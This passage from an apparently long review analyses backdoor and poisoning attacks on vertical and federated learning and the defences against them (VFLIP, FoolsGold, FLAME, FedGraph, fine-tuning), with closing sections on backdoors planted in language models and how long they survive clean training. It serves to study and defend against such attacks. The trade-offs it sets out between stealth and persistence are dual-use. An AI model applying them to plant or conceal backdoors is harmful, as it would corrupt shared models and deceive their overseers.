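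| Bank Marketing | embeddings | 93.7% | 90.9% | 100.0% | 9.4% |

Cho and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 84.4% without the VFLIP defence and 7.57% with it. In the four-party tests, VFLIP lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset. With three attackers among eight parties, it still kept the average attack success rate between 3% and 17%.

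VFLIP performed about as well when the attacker poisoned 10% as when it poisoned 90%. It also worked against very small triggers, which should draw fewer votes. Cho and colleagues credit the rebuilding step, which removes part of a trigger even when the trigger goes unflagged. They also tested an attacker who knew about the check and tampered with the autoencoder's training data. The tampering slightly raised the attack's success rate against VFLIP but badly weakened the backdoor itself.

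*HASSLE* later found VFLIP's protection inconsistent on NUS-WIDE and on the larger photographs of Imagenette, both of which Cho and colleagues had used. The voting rule also never lets the server discard an embedding when there are only two parties, as in many experiments on vertical learning. Discarding an embedding takes more than one vote, and with two parties it can receive at most one.

### Recovering the true embedding

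Liu and colleagues try to work out what an honest party would have sent. They assume that the combined embeddings of genuine customers follow a fairly simple pattern, which the server learns with an autoencoder. For each customer, the server then looks for the point l on the pattern that minimises

Σ ‖hᵢ − lᵢ‖, summed over the parties.

Suppose four parties each send one number, and for genuine customers the four numbers are always equal. If the server receives 2, 2, 2 and 9, the value with the smallest total distance to those numbers is 2, which assigns the whole error to the fourth party. Minimizing the squared distances would instead give 3.75, which matches none of the numbers. If only two parties send numbers, 2 and 9, every value from 2 to 9 gives the same total distance, so the server cannot tell which party is lying. The proof that minimizing the total distance recovers the true embedding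 therefore requires an honest majority.

The server also has to learn the pattern from data that may already contain poison. For a linear pattern, the proof requires the poisoned share β of the records to satisfy

β / (1 − β) ≤ 9 / (121 μ r),

where r is the number of dimensions in the pattern. The quantity μ is at least 1, and it is larger when some dimension depends on only a few customers. With r = 10 and μ = 1, the limit is 0.74%, or 73 customers in 10,000. If the other assumptions hold, an attacker who stays below the limit cannot disturb what the server learns, and one who goes above it might. By this reasoning, poisoning fewer records helps the defender.

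In the experiment, the trigger was one of the 1,000 text features in NUS-WIDE. With two parties, the defence cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.3% to 9.5%, while accuracy fell from 86.6% to 86.2%. With four parties, the success rate fell from 49.3% to 3.6% and accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%. The two-party result is better than the theoretical guarantee, which requires a majority of honest parties, because only one of the two was honest.

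Graphs complicate this approach. Yang points out in *RDC GVFL* that the embeddings of nodes in a graph depend on one another, which makes it hard to learn a suitable pattern. If the social network falsifies one customer's friendships, the friends' embeddings change too, but Liu and colleagues' proof assumes that most customers' embeddings are clean.

### Editing a few influential features

Chen and colleagues state the claim about small changes directly and test it on graphs. Their attacker holds some of the word columns and begins tampering partway through training. It finds which units in its own network respond to typical training papers of each class, then edits the less typical papers by raising the features that most strongly drive that response. This is meant to make the joint model depend more on the attacker's data. After training, the attacker uses a stand-in for the joint model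 to choose one edge to alter for each target.

The table shows results with two parties using graph convolutional networks. The random edits and the chosen edits changed the same number of features in the same number of papers.

| Graph | Success, clean training data | Success, random edits | Success, chosen edits | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 17.2% | 23.2% | 52.4% | 78.3% | 74.2% |
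| Cora-ML | 12.6% | 23.9% | 67.3% | 81.9% | 74.6% |
| Citeseer | 28.5% | 59.0% | 86.3% | 65.2% | 64.1% |
| PubMed | 52.5% | 63.5% | 89.9% | 77.6% | 75.6% |

On Cora, the chosen edits raised the success rate by 35 points and the random ones by 6, so the number of edits is a poor measure of the harm they do.

Over these four graphs and three types of network, normal accuracy fell by 0.9 to 7.3 points, an average of 3.2. The 7.3-point fall on Cora-ML is close to the 7.9 points that Metattack, which is designed to reduce accuracy, caused on the same graph with 5% of the edges, though the experiments differ in other ways. Chen and colleagues explain that a model that relies on the attacker's data makes less use of the other parties' data. The loss therefore comes from the way the attack works, and choosing the features more carefully would not necessarily remove it.

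The attacker could change between 1% and 10% of the features in each edited paper. On Cora, success rose with the limit and then levelled off, while a high limit reduced normal accuracy. The suggested limit of about 5% is a sensible compromise between success and accuracy, but the experiments did not measure how the chance of detection changes with the limit. The limit also applies to each paper separately, so the total number of changes can still be large.

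### How well the edits were hidden

Chen and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that their edits are hard to notice, one of which comes from the embeddings. For training papers of one class, the same two of the 16 numbers in each embedding stood out before and after the tampering. This suggests that the training embeddings kept their general shape, though it doesn't show how far they moved. In successful attacks, those two numbers no longer stood out after the attacker altered an edge at test time. A check on embeddings might therefore detect the attack at that stage, but Chen and colleagues did not try one.

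The other evidence is a test with FoolsGold, which looks for parties whose updates are too similar. For this test, Chen and colleagues had to give the server the gradients of each party's local model, which it would not normally see in vertical learning. Even so, FoolsGold caught the attacker in only 8.98% of runs on average. They take this as a sign of good concealment, but they also give the real reason, which is that there was only one attacker and so no accomplice sending similar updates. FoolsGold would have had the same difficulty even if the attacker had edited every feature it owned.

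FoolsGold's detection rate averaged about 15% with two parties, 8% with six and 4% with ten. A detector that accused one randomly chosen party in 40% of runs would have averaged 20%, 7% and 4%. It is hard to say whether FoolsGold detected anything without knowing how often it accused honest parties.

Chen and colleagues also report that FoolsGold slightly reduced the attack's success. That comparison looks unreliable because their two-party figures for "no defence" match their earlier results for a different way of choosing the edge. Compared with the figures for the same way of choosing the edge, the attack would have succeeded more often under FoolsGold than with no defence on three of the four graphs.

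### Reliance and queries

An attack that makes the joint model depend on one party changes something the lender can measure, because the lender owns the top model. Chen and colleagues define a contribution score. If aᵢ is the model's training accuracy when it receives only party i's data, then

contribution of i = sinh(5aᵢ / Σ aₖ), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all parties.

The sinh function exaggerates differences. Two parties that each reach 60% would each score 50%, but if one reached 72% and the other 48%, they would score 73% and 27%.

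In experiments on Cora, the attacker's contribution correlated with its success rate, at 0.91 with two parties, 0.87 with four and 0.47 with eight. Before the attack, the top model's weights on the attacker's embedding had a norm 0.094 larger than those on the honest party's, and afterwards the difference was 0.156.

The lender can use this as a warning sign only if it knows how large the difference should be without tampering. Chen and colleagues split Cora's words at random, so the two parties' data were about equally useful, and the weights still differed a little before any tampering. In the credit example, purchases may predict default much better than friendships do, so a model that relies on the shop may just have learned this. A sudden rise in reliance on one party partway through training would be more suspicious than a high level, although honest training can also shift reliance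 between parties.

The lender could also cap the influence of any one party. *HASSLE* included such a cap in its tests and concluded that no single defence works in every case. Having more partners helps somewhat, because each has less influence. Chen and colleagues' attack generally became less successful as the number of parties rose from two to ten.

Counting queries catches attackers who need many queries but misses those who need only one. An attacker without a good stand-in for the joint model can work by trial and error, asking for a new prediction after each change. Chen and colleagues tested such a search with a limit of 200 queries per target. On Cora, it used 182 on average and succeeded on 9% of targets, while their own method used one query and succeeded on 51%. A lender that investigated anyone who asked about the same customer ten times in an hour would stop the search but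 miss the one-query attack.

Returning only the predicted class, without probabilities, may not help much either. In one version, the attacker trained its stand-in on the known labels of the training papers instead of the joint model's probabilities. When the stand-in and the attacker's own network were of the same type, the attack succeeded on 62% of Cora targets, compared with 65% with the probabilities. In one test where the types differed, using the probabilities raised success from 29% to 68%.

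### A backdoor from four known papers

Yang and colleagues assume the attacker knows much less. It knows the labels of only four training papers, all in the class it wants the model to choose. Their backdoor succeeded on 99.1% to 100% of targets across three graphs and three types of network. On Cora, it succeeded on more than 80% of targets with only one known paper.

The trigger adds a small amount to the features of the target paper and of papers up to two links away. On Cora-ML, with a graph convolutional network, the backdoor worked 58.3% of the time when the trigger covered only the target and 99.8% when it also covered the target's neighbours. The lender would not see the additional edits directly because the features never leave the attacker's computers.

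Yang and colleagues measure stealth by the squared change in the attacker's embeddings,

‖H̃ − H‖²,

where H̃ is the output with the trigger and H the output without it. They treat a small value as a sign that the active party is unlikely to notice. Across the attacks they compared, a larger change generally went with a higher success rate, as one would expect if a trigger has to move the embedding in order to change the prediction. Larger triggers also worked better in their own attack.

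An attack's success does not depend only on how much it changes the embeddings. One team's backdoor moved them much less than VILLAIN, an attack that adds its trigger directly to the embedding, and succeeded more often. However, the team ran VILLAIN with a trigger ten times its default size, which probably made it look less stealthy than it usually is.

The lender cannot calculate this measure, since it receives H̃ and never learns what H would have been. The measure also does not account for how much each number in an embedding normally varies. Suppose one number in the shop's embeddings has a standard deviation of 2 and another has a standard deviation of 0.1. Moving either by 1 gives a squared change of 1, but this is half a standard deviation for the first number, which nobody would notice, and ten standard deviations for the second. The measure also does not show whether the altered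 embedding still fits what the other parties send.

It also treats each customer separately, although this backdoor tends to make customers' embeddings alike. Yang and colleagues assume that a successful trigger gives the affected nodes very similar embeddings, and their attacker uses this similarity to judge its progress, looking for an average cosine similarity of at least 0.985 on Cora with a graph convolutional network. If twenty loan applicants had almost identical shop embeddings but quite different bank records and friends, the lender would have good reason to investigate, even if each embedding had moved only slightly. A single applicant with the trigger would not show this pattern, and honest customers of the same class may also have similar embeddings.

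### Adding noise

A lender that cannot tell which embeddings are false can add random noise to all of them to try to blur whatever the attacker has planted. It can also add noise to the gradients it sends back, which makes it harder for a party to work out the labels. The table shows accuracy and attack success before and after each kind of noise is added. The rows for Chen and colleagues use the highest noise level they tried, and those for Cho and colleagues are for CIFAR-10.

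| Experiment | Noise in | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Cora | embeddings | 76.7% → 70.8% | 59.6% → 55.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, PubMed | embeddings | 77.7% → 67.8% | 94.2% → 90.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, two parties | gradients | 86.6% → 82.4% | 99.3% → 35.3% |
| Cho and colleagues, VILLAIN, labels unknown | gradients | 76.8% → 75.0% | 87.0% → 20.4% |
| Cho and colleagues, VILLAIN, labels known | gradients | 75.5% → 75.5% | 99.8% → 64.1% |
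| Cho and colleagues, trigger in data, labels known | gradients | 76.9% → 77.3% | 97.5% → 100.0% |

In both cases, adding noise to the embeddings reduced the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' joint model more than it reduced the attack's success. More noise did not reliably give more protection. On Cora, the attack succeeded on 49.7% of targets at the lowest noise level and 55.7% at the highest.

In Cho and colleagues' tests, noise in the gradients did best against VILLAIN when the attacker had to infer the labels. This held on four of the five datasets, but on Bank Marketing the attack's success rose from 46.0% to 52.6%. When the attacker already knew the labels and used the data trigger, the noise gave no protection on CIFAR-10 but cut success from 92.1% to 64.4% on Bank Marketing. Noise in the gradients barely affected the backdoor by Yang and colleagues, which does not require label inference.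 Noise in the embeddings reduced that backdoor's success, but only as the model's normal accuracy also fell.

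## Whether a smaller modification always serves the attacker

A modification small enough to escape detection may be too small for the backdoor to survive later training. Owners keep training their models on new data, and in federated learning honest parties keep sending updates after a dishonest one has left. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how these later updates dilute a backdoor until it stops working, and proposes a measure of "attack persistence" to track the decline.

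Suppose that in the simple credit model, with its score of w·x + t·z, the backdoor works as long as the trigger's weight t is above 2. Clean records do not themselves change t, but many training methods shrink every weight a little at each step to discourage needlessly complicated rules. If t shrinks by 1% per round, a backdoor that starts at 2.5 stops working in round 23, and one that starts at 10 stops working in round 161. In a real network, the trigger also shares weights with ordinary patterns, so clean records can change its effect directly.

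### Detection from above, removal from below

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, built a theory of federated backdoors on this opposition. They measure the size of an attack by its update deviation,

δ = ‖ average honest update − average malicious update ‖,

where both averages are expected values and the malicious parties train on their ordinary data plus some backdoored examples.

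The "anvil" in the title stands for detection and for averaging rules that limit the influence of any one update. Both should work better as δ grows, because most parties are honest and an update far from theirs stands out. Fenaux and colleagues infer that each of these defences has a threshold, δ₁, above which it stops every backdoor.

The "hammer" is removal. After combining the updates, the server trains the model a little further on a small clean dataset of its own:

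new model = (1 − γ) · combined model + γ · combined model after training on clean data,

with γ between 0 and 1. This fine-tuning pulls the weights towards those of a model that never saw the trigger. A weak backdoor disappears quickly. A strong one takes so much extra training that the model starts to lose what it learned from the honest parties. So removal has a threshold too, δ₂, below which it erases every backdoor.

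In an invented example, detection stops every attack with δ above δ₁ = 8, and fine-tuning erases every attack with δ below δ₂ = 5. The server catches an attack of size 10. Shrinking the attack to 6 lets it survive both detection and fine-tuning, but if the attacker shrinks it further to 4, fine-tuning erases it.

Now suppose a better fine-tuning method raises δ₂ to 9. Fine-tuning then removes every modification smaller than 9, and detection stops every one larger than 8, so no size works for the attacker. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of real defences achieves this, with δ₂ at least as large as δ₁.

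A server with only one kind of defence is always vulnerable to either small or large deviations. The attacker can shrink the attack if the server only looks for outliers, or strengthen it if the server only fine-tunes. Adding a second defence of the same kind doesn't help much. For example, fine-tuning combined with pruning (deleting suspicious units from the network) is still weak against large deviations.

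### Whether one distance is enough

Fenaux and colleagues argue for these propositions but do not prove them, and their experiments measured attack success and accuracy, but not δ, δ₁ or δ₂. Part of the argument looks doubtful because norm clipping shortens a long update but still uses it, so an attack far above the limit has the same effect as one exactly at the limit. If the attack at the limit works, all larger ones also work, and there is no δ₁. In tests by Dao and colleagues, Krum stopped updates of normal scale far better than greatly enlarged ones, which also conflicts with the theory.

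Two attacks with the same δ can look quite different to a detector. In the earlier example with four lenders, D's update of (3, −1) is 3.07 away from the honest average of (2.33, 2). An update of (4.67, 4), which is double that average, is the same distance away.

| Update | δ | Length | Cosine with the honest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 3.07 | 3.16 | 0.51 |
| (4.67, 4) | 3.07 | 6.15 | 1.00 |

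Clipping updates to a maximum length of 3.5 shortens the doubled update but doesn't change D's, while a check on direction flags D's update and passes the doubled one. The size of a modification would therefore have to be measured separately for each detector, in the quantity that detector checks.

The number of malicious parties also matters. If m of n parties send updates at distance δ from the honest average, a plain average shifts by mδ/n. With 20 parties and δ = 10, one attacker shifts it by 0.5 and eight shift it by 4. If fine-tuning can undo a shift of 1, then δ₂ is 20 against one attacker but only 2.5 against eight, although no single update looks more unusual. This calculation covers a single round.

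A single number may not capture a backdoor's persistence either. Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching backdoor into a language model with three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. Each version worked almost perfectly before they continued training on clean data only. One version then faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers remark that persistence "isn't even a 1-dimensional property", although they decline to draw firm conclusions from three cases. If they are right, two backdoors with the same δ could need different amounts of fine-tuning to remove.

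### Twenty parties and a fully informed attacker

For their main test, Fenaux and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 parties, up to eight of them malicious. The attacker knew the defence and its settings, and saw the honest updates in each round before sending its own. The researchers fitted a separate attack to each defence and used an attack success rate of 50% as the threshold for counting a defence as broken.

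The table shows the fewest malicious parties that broke each defence, first alone and then with fine-tuning. Where eight parties were not enough, it gives the success rate with eight. Multi-Metrics scores updates by direction and two kinds of distance, and keeps the best 30%. Median-of-means averages the updates within random groups, then takes the median of those averages.

| Defence | Parties needed, alone | Attack success | Parties needed, with fine-tuning | Attack success |
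|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | more than 8 | 26.9% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | more than 8 | 13.7% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | more than 8 | 35.5% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5% | 4 | 67.9% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 99.8% | 2 | 84.7% |
| Fine-tuning only | 1 | 87.5% | – | – |

Each defence, used alone, failed against four or fewer malicious parties. Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics worked when combined with fine-tuning, including when the parties had uneven data and on the MNIST handwritten digits. Clipping and median-of-means failed even with fine-tuning. Both limit a malicious update without excluding it, so some of it probably reaches the model in every round. According to the theory, the two kinds of defence should be combined, but it does not predict which pairs will work.

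A defence that "holds" in this sense might not satisfy a lender. With eight malicious parties, the attack on Multi-Metrics plus fine-tuning still worked on more than a third of its targets. Simpler attacks not fitted to the defences succeeded only 3% to 4% of the time in 11 of 12 tests, so part of the fitted attack had clearly survived the defence. The defences also reduced accuracy. With eight malicious parties, the undefended model classified 84.6% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 74.9% to 79.6% for the three successful combinations.

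Removing a backdoor requires clean data. The server in these experiments had 2,000 trusted images, or 4% of the training set, slightly fewer than the 2,400 that an average party held. Using more images helped little. Dao and colleagues' objection to FLTrust's trusted data also applies here, though the harm from an unrepresentative sample is different. Fine-tuning the credit model on data with hardly any farmers might erase both the backdoor and what the model had learned about farmers from lender C.

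The server cannot measure how well a backdoor works without knowing the trigger, so it needs another way to decide when to stop fine-tuning. Fenaux and colleagues found that stopping at the highest accuracy on ordinary images was a safe choice for all three combinations, whether one, two, four or eight parties were malicious.

The researchers designed attacks for 13 existing defences but ran only seven of them. Two of the other six targeted combinations of defences that included one that had already failed. The remaining four targeted newer outlier detectors, which the researchers expected to fail like Krum and Multi-Metrics. They left text and audio to future work.

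A larger omission is that the experiments on combined defences do not include an attack designed to accept a smaller δ in exchange for a backdoor that lasts longer. Fenaux and colleagues reason that the best attack on a detector gets as close to δ₁ as it can, so it must also be the best attack on that detector followed by fine-tuning. That is true if δ alone determines whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning, but if durability has other causes, the attacker could benefit from this trade.

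### Fewer poisoned examples can be harder to erase

A backdoor learned from a few examples can still be hard to remove. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) planted four kinds of backdoor in image classifiers by poisoning between 0.5% and 20% of CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned the models on clean images. Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the backdoors when at least 10% of the data was poisoned, but it usually failed at lower rates.

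The table shows attack success for the two lowest rates. In the last column, the researchers replaced the network's final layer with random weights and retrained the layers before it.

| Attack | Poisoned share | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After replacing the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 1% | 100% | 99.8% | 3.2% |
| BadNet | 0.5% | 100% | 99.1% | 7.4% |
| Blended | 1% | 98.1% | 82.4% | 8.5% |
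| Blended | 0.5% | 92.5% | 76.0% | 6.5% |
| SSBA | 1% | 79.5% | 30.2% | 5.6% |
| SSBA | 0.5% | 50.2% | 12.7% | 2.5% |
| Label-Consistent | 1% | 99.2% | 94.8% | 65.0% |
| Label-Consistent | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 22.2% |

Min and colleagues traced the difference to the network's internal vectors. When 10% of the training images were poisoned, the vectors for images with the trigger formed a separate group, and a small adjustment to the final layer was enough to remove the backdoor. With 1% poisoned, they were mixed in with those for clean images of the target class. The spectral test also depends on this separation, so an attacker who poisons fewer images can make the backdoor harder to find inside the model and harder to remove.

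The results still support part of the theory. In the table, the backdoors that worked best before fine-tuning also survived it best, and the weak SSBA backdoors mostly disappeared. Survival seems to depend on how firmly the model has learned the rule, which the number of poisoned examples predicts poorly. That number is also different from δ, which these experiments, run on a single model with no separate parties, did not measure.

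A server can respond by fine-tuning more aggressively. Replacing the final layer reduced the average attack success rate to 15.1%, compared with 74.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, but lowered accuracy by 2.9 points from its original level. Adjusting only the final layer did not help, leaving the average success rate at 90.9%. This is a problem for a lender in vertical learning, which can retrain its own top model but needs the other parties' cooperation to change theirs.

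Results for language models are similarly mixed. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) compares several kinds of backdoor after fine-tuning on clean data. The simplest almost vanished, with a persistence score of zero in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. One variant scored 91% in a model a third of that size but only 4% in the larger one. BadEdit became more persistent as models grew, although it only ever worked about half the time. A backdoor can apparently be both unreliable and durable, which would be unexpected if backdoors differed only in overall strength.

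### One, two or three dishonest parties

An attacker can also reduce the size of an attack by controlling fewer parties. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied ten parties that jointly fine-tune a language model. Like FoolsGold, the FedGraph method relies on dishonest parties resembling one another more than honest ones do. It links any two parties whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8, then looks for parties with an unusual position in the resulting network.

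With four malicious parties, FedGraph caught 95.5% of their updates on average and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the honest ones. FLAME caught about 19% and flagged half of the honest ones. FLAME was part of the best combination in the image experiments by Fenaux and colleagues, but the image result may not carry over to language models.

The next table gives averages over five attacks with fewer malicious parties.

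| Malicious parties | Malicious updates caught | Honest updates flagged | Attack success, plain average | Attack success, FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 11.6% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 85% | 7.0% | 15.9% | 0% |
| 3 | 65% | 6.3% | 37.9% | 6.8% |

As with FoolsGold, a lone attacker was hard to catch. Detection fell to 30–40%, and only about a quarter of the flags were correct. But the attack had also become much weaker, succeeding on an average of 10% of targets without any defence and on almost none with FedGraph. Chen, Zhou and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to choose between being effective and staying hidden.

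The attacks behind these averages differed widely in success. With one malicious party and no defence, three of the five never worked, one worked 13% of the time and one worked 37% of the time. FedGraph caught only 40% of the updates from the most successful attack, but that attack's success rate still fell to 1%. Discarding some of a lone attacker's updates may be enough to stop a weak backdoor from forming, so even a mediocre detector could be useful.

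Detection was not always easier with more attackers. FedGraph caught a smaller share of malicious updates with three malicious parties than with two, mainly because of one attack, Sleeper, whose trigger is a phrase about the current year. With three parties, FedGraph caught 17% of Sleeper's updates, and the backdoor worked 34% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence. Another attack succeeded on 36% of targets with two malicious parties and on 4% with three. Swings like this suggest the table is a rough guide at best. If each test lasted ten rounds, as the detailed set-up states, a 30% detection rate for a single malicious party means FedGraph flagged it only three times.

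The lone attacker could not easily compensate by sending a larger update. The main experiments multiplied malicious updates by 1.2. When the researchers multiplied them by 2, the model broke down and produced strings such as "2024 2024", which any user would notice.

Poisoning less of each malicious party's data also made the attack much weaker but only slightly harder to detect. Cutting the poisoned share from 80% to 20% lowered the average success rate from 74.8% to 28.3% under plain averaging, while FedGraph's detection rate fell only from 94% to 86.5%. Almost none of the attacks worked against FedGraph at either level.

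### Attacking now and then

An attacker can also make an attack smaller by spacing it out over time. *STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) simulates four agencies that train a shared model to recognise crimes in surveillance video. One agency teaches the model to treat crimes in poorly lit scenes as normal, either in every round of the attack or only in some. The results below are averages over five versions of the attack. FedProx is a form of federated learning that discourages each party's model from moving far from the shared one.

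| Attack | Training method | Fall in normal accuracy | Peak attack success | Rounds until success stayed below 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional | plain averaging | 1.7 points | 56.7% | 120 |
| Continuous | plain averaging | 7.5 points | 77.1% | 82 |
| Occasional | FedProx | 1.0 points | 54.2% | 119 |
| Continuous | FedProx | 4.2 points | 72.6% | 136 |

The occasional attack was weaker at its peak and did much less damage to normal accuracy, which varied by 2 to 3 points between rounds anyway. Kaur and colleagues also describe it as more durable, but the evidence for that is weak. Under plain averaging, the difference comes from one version of the attack, which lasted 250 rounds when occasional and 53 when continuous. For the other four versions, the two averages were nearly equal, at 88 and 89 rounds. Under FedProx, the continuous attack lasted longer.

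Some of the remaining "success" may also be ordinary error, since an unpoisoned model would miss some crimes in bad light. The study measures stealth only by the fall in accuracy and does not test whether a check on updates would have caught either attack.

Some backdoors hardly fade after the attacker leaves. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an experiment on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data in which the server used the FLAME detector throughout. Malicious parties took part for 400 rounds and then left. Two older backdoors gradually weakened after that, but a newer one, whose trigger the attacker had optimised, stayed effective. It both evaded the detector and survived the later honest training, so these two goals did not conflict for this attack.

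Hu and colleagues planted backdoors in language models that run commands, and compared poisoned documents that imitate chat transcripts with documents written as ordinary prose. Prose should be harder to filter out because it has no distinctive format, although they did not run a filter to check. At the same poisoning rate, prose was also far more effective, producing a backdoor that worked on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for the transcripts. The strongest backdoor they planted lost no strength between the first and last stages of clean training.
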